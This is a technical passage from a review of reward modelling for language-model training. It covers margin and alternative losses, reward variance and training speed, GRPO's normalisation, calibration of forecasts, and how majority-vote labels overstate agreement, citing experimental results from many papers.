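Margins had a more visible effect on the scores themselves, which became more extreme and split into two clusters, more so with the larger margin. Based on the derivation, this is probably because at m = 3 even a 60–40 pair ends up 2.3 apart, so few pairs remain in the middle. Meta's researchers concluded that reward calibration deserved more work, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. They also standardised the rewards before training the policy, which cancels a common scale factor but does not merge the two clusters.

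*Llama 2* also describes its reward models as well calibrated, citing average scores that rise with the quality ratings three reviewers gave on a seven-point scale. This supports the ordering of the scores, but not the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses and kept 6,766 pairs for training. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model with each of three losses: the plain loss, a loss that subtracts a graded margin of 1, 2 or 3 from the gap, and a "scaled" loss that multiplies the plain loss by 1, 2 or 3. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

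| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best both times. The margin loss tied with the plain loss in the first row, but it raised accuracy on safety prompts from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered accuracy on reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. When the team used the three losses to train a policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, the results were too close to tell apart. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points each way.

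A developer can use the information in strength ratings without demanding wider gaps. Scaling the loss also does less harm to calibration, because if every judgment of a pair gets the same weight, the weight cancels out and the best forecast is still q. Some researchers call this kind of weighting a margin too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10 under the name "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", whereas *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) subtracts the margin from the gap, as Meta did. The word "calibrated" also has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia call Bradley-Terry models "not calibrated", meaning that the scores have no fixed range. Their best model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

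Strength of preference also differs from the share of people who hold it. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, but A's supporters call A much better (m = 3) and B's supporters call B slightly better (m = 1). The loss is then lowest at a reward gap of 1, which forecasts that 73% of people will prefer A, although only 50% do. Weighting the two groups' labels 3 to 1 instead of using margins would give 75%, and weighting them 10 to 1 would give 91%. A developer may well want rewards that count strong feelings more heavily, but the gap between such rewards no longer forecasts how many people will prefer A.

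The defence of margins therefore holds only in part when annotators set them. These margins add information, but an evaluator would need to know how strongly people on each side feel about a new pair to correct its forecast, and nobody has rated the responses that a policy has just written.

### Margins that models set for themselves

Strength ratings are expensive, so several teams have replaced them with a model's estimates. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 grade the pairs in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Training with margins from these grades raised accuracy on the dataset's test set from 60.77% to 61.68%.

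A later version of the method needs no grader. It computes the average gap in favour of the chosen response in each batch of training pairs, then uses that average as the margin for every pair with a smaller gap. Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on Anthropic's data. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained between 0.15 and 0.72 points.

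The rule pushes for larger gaps on the pairs where the model is least sure. If the batch average is 1, the forecast for a pair that people split 60–40 rises to 67.5%, while the forecast for a 90–10 pair stays at about 89% because the margin applies only to that pair's dissenting labels. A gap near zero is the correct forecast for a near-tie, but Qin and colleagues regard it as a sign that the model lacks confidence and cannot tell the responses apart. They report accuracy and the quality of the responses that the reward models selected, but no calibration measure.

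In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. They used the models' average gap d between the chosen and rejected responses to measure preference strength and set the margin. GPT-4 agreed with the original label more often when d was higher. In the validation set, it agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest d, 54.4% of pairs with d near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest d, where the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

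A margin of this kind changes sign when the two responses swap places, which changes the mathematics. The average loss becomes

−q ln σ(Δ − d) − (1 − q) ln σ(d − Δ)

and reaches its minimum at Δ = d + ln( q / (1 − q) ). If the ten models' forecasts were right to begin with, d is already the true log-odds and the new gap is exactly twice as wide. This is pure scale inflation, and the defence works: subtracting d restores the right forecast, and the ten models can compute d for any new pair. But d comes from the same labels as everything else, so it adds no new evidence about people. At most, averaging ten models removes some noise. (The paper's formula places the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. The text makes clear that the authors meant it to widen the gaps.)

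The team found that applying margins to all the data improved accuracy but did not make the reward model safer to train against. In reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, policies trained with either the plain model or the margin model drifted rapidly and erratically in the later stages. Policies drifted steadily when the team had also flipped or softened the labels that the ten models' votes contradicted, so correcting the labels seems to have mattered more than widening the gaps.

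The act-adaptive margin of Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, needs only one model. The authors built reward models for role-playing chatbots, and kept each model's ability to generate text alongside its scoring. The margin is

M = ln π(chosen) − ln π(rejected)

where π is the probability that the model itself would write the response. If the model finds the chosen response much more natural than the rejected one, the authors take it to be confident in the label, and the loss requires a wider gap.

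M also changes sign when the responses swap places. If M is treated as fixed at each training step, the best gap is again the true log-odds plus M. The reward therefore reflects both how many people prefer a response and how likely the model was to write it. An evaluator can subtract M from the gap to recover the forecast, but the raw gap may be far off. The formula sums log-probabilities over all the words, so M can be large merely because one response is longer.

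The reported gains are the largest for any margin method. The table gives agreement with human labels, averaged over characters that were in the training data and new ones:

| Training method | Knowledge consistency | Character attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin only | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Margin and continued training on text generation | 68.6% | 66.4% |
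| Full method, with added unlabelled data | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The headline improvement of 13 points comes from the full method; the margin alone accounts for 8.5 and 6.4 points. The baseline was also weak. Trained on fewer than 5,000 labelled pairs for each quality, it scored 50.8% and 52.0% on new characters, barely better than guessing. With so little data, the model's own estimate of what a character would say may add information that the labels lack, which would explain why the margin helped so much more here than elsewhere. Fang and colleagues measured agreement with human choices and the quality of the resulting chatbots, but not calibration.

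Later papers that adapt the margin to each pair include *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) and *APLOT* (2025). *APLOT* argues that fixed or heuristic margins require extra annotation and may still miss subtle differences between responses.

### Hinge, focal and other losses

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of losses. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and with each of seven alternatives, most of them meant to widen the gap. They did not test Meta's version, which subtracts m inside the logistic function.

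In these formulas, p is the forecast probability that people prefer the chosen response. The hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), falls linearly until the gap reaches m, then stays at zero. The margin squared error is (gap − m)². The focal loss multiplies the plain loss by (1 − p)^γ, which concentrates training on hard pairs, where p is low. A variant with a penalty applies the factor (2 − 2p)^γ only when p is above one half. The tempered logarithm replaces −ln p with (1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t) for a negative t. The temperature version divides the gap by a constant T.

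The last column lists published scores. The best gaps follow from the formulas, assuming unlimited labels and, for the two focal losses, γ = 2.

| Loss | Best gap when 80% prefer A | Best gap on an exact tie | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.39 | 0 | 93.8 |
| With temperature T | 1.39 × T | 0 | 93.7 |
| Focal | 0.52 | 0 | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | 1.06 | 0.44 either way | 93.4 |
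| Hinge | m | anything from −m to m | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | unlimited | unlimited, either way | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | 0.6 × m | 0 | 92.3 |

Plain Bradley-Terry scored highest, and the eighth loss, which scores each response separately instead of comparing the two, came last with 87.6. Bradley-Terry's lead is small, however, and with 2,985 test cases, chance alone gives each score an uncertainty of at least 0.4 points. When Liu and colleagues removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark, the same model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, a change as large as the difference between the plain loss and the hinge loss.

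Losses that give nearly the same accuracy can have very different effects on forecasts. The same gap minimizes the hinge loss whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A, so later recalibration can't separate those pairs. When people are evenly split, every gap up to the margin m in either direction gives the same expected loss, so arbitrary distinctions within that range aren't penalized.

The focal loss with penalty goes further and rewards predictions that favour one response. Liu and colleagues say it is meant to discourage predictions close to a tie. When people are evenly split, a forecast of 50% has a higher expected loss than a forecast of 61% for either response. More labels would not fix this, because the loss function itself makes the expected loss lower for picking a side. The tempered logarithm is more extreme, because with any majority, however small, the expected loss is lowest at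 a forecast of 100% for the preferred response.

The ordinary focal loss errs in the opposite direction, giving a forecast of 63% when the true share is 80%. The margin squared error is the Brier score in another unit. The gap that minimizes it is m(2q − 1), so an evaluator can calculate q from the gap. Yet it had one of the lowest accuracies, so a loss that preserves the probabilities doesn't necessarily rank responses most accurately. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how well calibrated any of these models were.

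### Contrastive training

"Contrastive" covers several methods that train a model by comparing examples, and some are close to the plain Bradley-Terry loss. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) proposes a contrastive loss that treats each label as wrong with probability ε, and proves that the gap converges to ln((1 − ε)/ε). When ε is 0.1, this limit is 2.2, which corresponds to a forecast of 90%. The result assumes one label per pair, and the limit is the same for every pair, whether or not the preference is clear. This loss stops the gap from growing forever, which a margin does not. For their main experiments, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović preferred a loss that pulls each response's reward toward a fixed value of its own.

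*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley-Terry loss to single steps of reasoning. Its reward model compares a correct next step with a plausible but incorrect one, often a later step from the same solution placed too early. The share of incorrect steps that the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The new model also had the better combination of the two error rates across a range of thresholds, so it seems to separate the steps better rather than just score them more strictly. Much of the gain came from the data, since the pairwise loss with 12,000 pairs and no added examples reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted only to 61.1%.

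The authors argue that the model needs only to rank steps correctly, not separate them by an arbitrarily large amount. Correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several candidates, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gap also matters. By their own formula, the gap multiplies the odds that the policy takes the better step by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by 148.

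The Fudan team's contrastive training uses no preferences. One of its methods, SimCSE, passes the same text through the reward model twice with small random disturbances. It then trains the model to represent the two passes similarly and other texts differently. This is meant to spread out the model's internal representations, in which chosen and rejected responses had largely overlapped. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies slightly better than those trained on the plain reward model. But the loss also pushes apart the representations of two equally good answers, and nothing in it keeps their scores close.

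The team's other method, MetaRM, widens the score differences directly. The current policy generates several unlabelled responses to each prompt. At every training step, MetaRM temporarily shifts the reward model's parameters in the direction that spreads the scores of these responses apart. It then computes the ordinary loss on human preferences with the shifted parameters and uses the result to update the original ones. This favours changes that fit the human labels and also spread the scores of the policy's responses.

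Human judges preferred the resulting policy to one from ordinary training on 67% of helpfulness prompts, preferred the ordinary one on 5%, and rated the rest as ties. For summaries, the figures were 54% and 27%. Repeating the cycle helped for three or four rounds, and then the win rate against the starting model fell. Wang and colleagues at Fudan suggest that the reward may no longer have been entirely reliable by then. The wider spread in rewards evidently helped the policy learn for a while, but the team had no labels on the new responses, so they could not check whether people would have made the same distinctions as the reward model.

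## Raising reward variance to speed up training

Wider reward gaps can speed up reinforcement learning, a benefit unrelated to forecasting. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the scores of its responses, so a policy learns little when its responses all score about the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses. This is the best argument for training reward models to discriminate more, because it applies even if they already rank every response correctly.

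### Why similar scores slow a policy down

Take a simplified policy with one adjustable number θ(y) for each possible response y to a prompt. The probability π(y) of a response is exp(θ(y)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all responses, and the policy's average reward is V = Σ π(y) r(y). The slope of V with respect to θ(y) is

π(y) · ( r(y) − V )

Training therefore makes a response more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below, by an amount that depends on its distance from the average. When the likely responses score about the same, every slope is close to zero, which researchers call a vanishing gradient. Since π(y) is at most 1, the sum of the squared slopes is at most the reward variance, Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)².

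Suppose four equally likely responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean score is 0.5, so the slope for the best one is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1. If they instead score 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the ranking and the mean are the same, but the slope is 0.25 × (0.52 − 0.5) = 0.005, a twentieth as steep.

A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it doesn't, because low reward variance makes the higher derivatives small as well. For ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, they obtain

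time ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

"Time" is how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The variance is averaged over the training prompts and measured on the policy before training starts. C depends on the size of the gain, the drift penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. For the simplified policy the power is −1/2, so the same fall raises the minimum time about 32-fold.

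The bound holds for gains in any reward, including the true reward that the reward model is meant to approximate, because a policy that barely changes cannot improve much by any measure. Low variance therefore guarantees slow training, but high variance does not guarantee fast training or better responses. The proof also assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few responses.

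### Perfect accuracy and slow training

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance. Razin and colleagues construct one that ranks every response correctly but whose scores all lie within a range of width 1/T. Training time then grows at least in proportion to T, which can be arbitrarily large. They compare it with a reward model that gives one good response a score of 1 and ranks the others in the wrong order, all with low scores. This model ranks nearly all pairs incorrectly, yet training with it raises the true reward by the required amount in a time inversely proportional to the good response's initial probability.

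A developer could fix the squeezed model by multiplying its scores by T. This fails if the scores already span the full range but only responses that the policy almost never writes score high. If a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 1 and everything else scores close to 0, the variance is only about 0.0001. The same reward model has a variance of about 0.25 for a policy that writes that response half the time. Therefore, no ranking of reward models by their usefulness in training can hold for every policy. But Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when a developer only picks the best of several finished responses.

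### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judges. They relabelled the preferences in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses, according to ArmoRM's scores. They used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and the rest to train the policy, a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

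The team trained five reward models, varying how many of the training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own responses instead of pairs from UltraFeedback. A sixth model copied ArmoRM's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved the order of the responses and so kept the model perfectly accurate. The team also trained the policy directly on ArmoRM's scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
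|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

These variances are comparable because the team first put all the reward models on the same scale. For each model, they scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts, subtracted the mean of the 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, and the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would leave its entry in the table unchanged, so the results give no reason to inflate the scale of the scores.

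However, normalisation doesn't remove arbitrary distinctions. Suppose a model's total variance is 1, of which 0.3 lies within prompts. If we add an unrelated quantity with variance 1 to each response's score, the total rises to 2 and the part within prompts to 1.3. After normalisation, the reward variance is 0.65, more than double the original 0.3, without any new information about the responses.

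After one epoch of training (here, half a pass through the prompts), reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.834. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.283 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.507 on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.940. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the true reward, ArmoRM's score, faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

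The correlation between variance and the gain in the reward used for training was higher still, at 0.982, but partly because a wider spread of scores increases both. If two reward models improve the policy equally and one spreads its scores twice as widely, the gain in its scores is twice as large. The correlation with ArmoRM's score does not have this problem.

The evidence comes from only six reward models, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the perfectly accurate model, which the team built to have low variance. The other five models rank in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's own responses, so either could explain why some worked better.

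Repeats with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave much weaker correlations between variance and true gain: 0.409 in the same set-up, 0.391 with another model replacing ArmoRM, and 0.259 when the policy's initial training used the same data as the reward models. Combining variance with accuracy raised these to 0.892, 0.732 and 0.286. Another repeat rescaled each reward model so that all had the same average variance on the initial policy. The theorem then implies the same minimum time for all, and the correlation between the variances before rescaling and the true gain was 0.279.

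The five ordinary reward models show that higher reward variance can carry information. Training on the policy's own responses doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0%. The scores spread out at least partly because the model had learned which of the policy's responses ArmoRM preferred.

### High variance with low accuracy

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four publicly available reward models instead of training their own. The table gives the results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

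| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest gain in true reward, while GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance and the highest gain in true reward. The experiments covered six starting policies with one training method and three of the same policies with another. In all nine cases, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models on every policy's responses. This supports the reply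 that the source of the variance matters more than its amount.

The advantage of an imperfect reward model also fades with longer training. In the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the true reward levelled off sooner than in training on ArmoRM itself, and it could then fall while the reward model's score kept rising. With more accurate reward models, the policy typically reached a given level of true reward with less drift from its starting point. Higher variance therefore helps most in short training runs, which are common partly because developers want to stop before the true reward falls.

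Razin and colleagues leave open how best to raise reward variance. They suggest training the reward model to produce larger margins, and they warn against just multiplying all the scores. They argue that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. In preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards did not change the trends they had found.

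### Stretching the scores within a group

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, proposed changing the scores after the reward model has produced them. Their method starts with a group of n responses to one prompt, with scores r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ under the initial policy. It replaces the scores with new values z₁ to zₙ that maximise

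Σ pᵢzᵢ²

under three conditions. The new scores must stay between a lower limit m and an upper limit M, keep the same weighted mean Σ pᵢrᵢ, and never reverse the order of two responses. With the mean fixed, maximising the sum of squares also maximises the variance.

The solution has at most three distinct values: the limits M and m, and one value in between. If it had two different values strictly between the limits, one could raise the higher value slightly and lower the other to keep the mean. This would increase the variance without breaking any of the conditions, so the original scores could not have been the solution. Yang and colleagues use this fact to find the solution quickly, which adds almost no time to training.

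If four equally likely responses score 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.00025. The adjusted scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their variance is 0.25, a thousand times as large. If all four original scores were 0.1 higher, the adjusted scores would be 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.

The adjustment uses only the scores, their limits and the policy's probabilities, so it adds no information about which responses people prefer. It also loses information about how much the scores differ, because 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 become 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same values as the near-ties. No pair is reversed, but responses with different scores can become tied. If the rewards are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the original near-ties imply forecasts of at most 51% for the better response. After the adjustment, the forecast is 73% for some pairs and 50% for the others.

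In real groups the probabilities are rarely equal. The probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so one response may be far more probable than all the others combined. The condition on the mean then keeps that response's score close to its original value. The method moves the scores of all higher-ranked responses to the upper limit and those of all lower-ranked responses to the lower limit, however small the original differences were.

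Yang and colleagues added this adjustment to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, and called the result GRPO with reward variance increase (GRPOVI). They trained a Pythia policy with two of the public reward models from the previous experiment, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. They used eight responses per prompt, and ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. With both reward models, GRPOVI reached a clearly higher true reward than GRPO after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts. These results are averages of four runs.

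This is good evidence that the method speeds up early training. But each run made only one pass through the prompts, so it may have ended before any reversal like the one Razin and colleagues observed. The study also doesn't measure whether people would agree with the larger distinctions.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their result may explain the success of rule-based rewards, such as those used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, since three-valued scores resemble verdicts of positive, neutral and negative. The comparison is limited because a rule-based score of 1 or 0 depends on whether the answer is correct, whereas the adjustment can give 1 and 0 to two answers that the reward model scored almost equally.

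### What GRPO does to the size of a gap

GRPO itself rescales the scores. For each prompt it takes the group's scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

advantage = ( rᵢ − mean ) / standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the advantages, because it also multiplies the standard deviation that the scores are divided by. But this division also gives every group whose scores differ at all the same spread of advantages, including a group of near-ties.

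| Scores of four responses | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.283 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.016 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (the line above after GRPOVI's adjustment) | 0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The last two lines raise a problem for the explanation of GRPOVI's success. In the published algorithm, the adjusted scores pass through GRPO's normalisation before reaching the policy. Normalisation cancels the thousandfold rise in variance, so the adjustment changes only the pattern of the advantages. GRPOVI's speed must therefore come from something other than the size of the variance. For example, it gives equal weight to all the responses at the top of the group, which may make training less sensitive to a single extreme score.

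*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or 5.

Whether the scale of rewards matters depends on the training method. Without normalisation, larger rewards weaken the drift penalty relative to the reward, as in the InstructGPT objective. They may have little effect on step size, because Adam, the optimiser that Razin and colleagues used, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. GRPO normalises rewards, so multiplying them all by the same constant changes neither the step size nor the balance between reward and penalty.

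Differences in scale between prompts still matter under GRPO. Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying the penalty by that standard deviation. In the table, the group of near-ties has a standard deviation one-fortieth that of the group with clear differences, so its penalty is 40 times weaker relative to the original scores.

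### Evidence that normalisation amplifies noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as the response's true value plus random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 1, error accounts for 1% of the variance in the scores. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, error accounts for 80%. GRPO rescales the scores in both groups to the same standard deviation, so the mostly random scores in the second group affect the policy as much as the accurate scores in the first.

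They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a Bradley-Terry reward model and eight responses per prompt. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark judged by a language model, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty is about 3 or 4 points each way. The policy's responses also became slightly more varied. On mathematics problems, where a checker gives 1 or 0 without error, the division made little difference.

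*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for graded rewards. After division by the standard deviation, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. With GRPO's normalisation, the noise in a prompt's estimated gradient has a lower limit inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

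*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case from recommendation systems. Its reward for a recommended item is the share of respondents who named it. Suppose one list in a group of eight contains an item that 1 respondent in 40 named, and the other lists score zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that list an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 respondents had named the item. One training run with these rewards became unstable after about 850 steps, when its drift from the starting policy rose from 0.6 to 47. The paper treats this run as a worst case. Another model trained normally once the team controlled the length of its lists, and for that model, dividing by the standard deviation improved the results.

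Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid most of the problem because their standard deviation cannot be tiny unless the group is very large. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, it lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with such rewards, GRPO's update is still proportional to the group's standard deviation. Groups whose rewards are nearly all the same therefore have less influence than evenly split ones, though more than they would if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. Graded scores lack this protection, and a small standard deviation among them may only mean that the responses are equally good.

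Two other studies caution against dropping the division everywhere. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Standard GRPO solved 52.6% of the test problems, and a variant that did not normalise for standard deviation or response length solved 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The difference between the methods was no larger than the variation between runs. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Without the division, average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%, and the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76.3% to zero. The division is thus most likely to do harm in the usual setting of RLHF, where a reward model gives noisy, graded scores to responses that are often about equally good.

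### Overconfidence in models trained to state probabilities

GRPO's normalisation also directly affects sharpness and calibration when the policy outputs a probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast uncertain yes-or-no events, and they mention preference modelling as a similar task. The reward was the negative of the log loss, a strictly proper scoring rule that should lead to calibrated forecasts.

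Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and the model forecasts 0.8 half the time and 0.9 the other half. If the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.118 higher than 0.8. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores 0.693 lower. On average 0.9 does worse, since 0.8 × 0.118 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.044. But GRPO compares forecasts made for the same outcome and divides by their spread, which makes the two differences equal in size. The forecast of 0.9 then scores higher 80% of the time and lower by the same amount 20% of the time, so training pushes the model towards it. As the forecasts become more extreme, the penalty for being wrong shrinks further relative to the reward for being right.

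In a simulation with 20 categories of questions, the GRPO model ended up forecasting 0.99, the highest value available, for every category with a true rate above one half, and 0.01 for every category below. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when Bereket and Leskovec removed the division. Accuracy was 75% in both cases. They found the same pattern when a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, and accuracy was 67% and 68%.

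The simulation shows how added sharpness can destroy information. The true rates came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the best possible resolution is 0.083. A model that only sorts categories by whether their true rate is above or below one half has a resolution of 0.063. Recalibration could replace its forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.75 and 0.25, but it couldn't distinguish a category with a true rate of 55% from one with a rate of 95%.

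*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. It showed that normalisation shifts the forecasts towards a different target, which divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the scores that the model's forecasts would receive if that outcome occurred. In the example above, with a large group, a true probability of 80% becomes a target of 96%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another.

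Ye and colleagues then trained a language model with 106 billion parameters to search the news and forecast real events. Normalisation made the Brier and logarithmic scores progressively worse during training, but the share of events for which the model's top choice was correct barely changed. The Murphy decomposition showed that the damage was mainly to reliability, with little loss of resolution, and they describe the problem as excessive sharpening. Recalibration could therefore repair most of the damage, unlike in the simulation.

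## Preference data that overstate agreement among people

Training data that overstate how much people agree can also widen reward gaps, even if the developer doesn't change the loss or rescale the scores. When three out of five people prefer the first of two responses, many datasets record only that the first response won. A reward model trained on such records learns to predict more lopsided preferences than people actually have.

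### Hard labels, soft labels and majority votes

When 60% of annotators prefer one response, a hard label records only that it won, while a soft label records the 0.6. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines soft labels as estimates of the true probability that people prefer a response. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a forecast of 60% with this soft label, but with a hard label it keeps falling as the forecast approaches 100%.

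Hard labels are still right on average if each comes from one randomly chosen person. Among many pairs on which people split 60–40, about 60% of these labels favour the more popular response, so a model that generalises across similar pairs learns to forecast 60%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) relies on this fact to train language models to judge pairs of responses. Its strictly proper training objectives recover, in expectation, the true share of people who prefer a response, even from single labels.

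Majority voting removes this protection. If 60% of people prefer response A, the majority of a five-person panel picks A 68% of the time, and a model trained on these majority votes learns to predict 68%. The table shows the results for other percentages.

| Share who prefer A | Chance that a panel of five picks A | Gap learned from individual votes | Gap learned from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
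| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 2.20 | 4.75 |

Training on the majority vote of five people roughly doubles every reward gap. This is close to scale inflation, so recalibrating on individual votes could undo most of it. A developer who pays for more annotators and then takes the majority gets a more overconfident model. With 101 people on each panel, the forecast for a pair that splits people 60–40 rises to 98%.

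Majority labels can also mislead an evaluator. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a question on which people split 62%, 25% and 13% among three answers. A model that gives the first answer a probability of 62% is exactly right, but it appears underconfident under the standard ECE, which treats the majority label as the correct answer.

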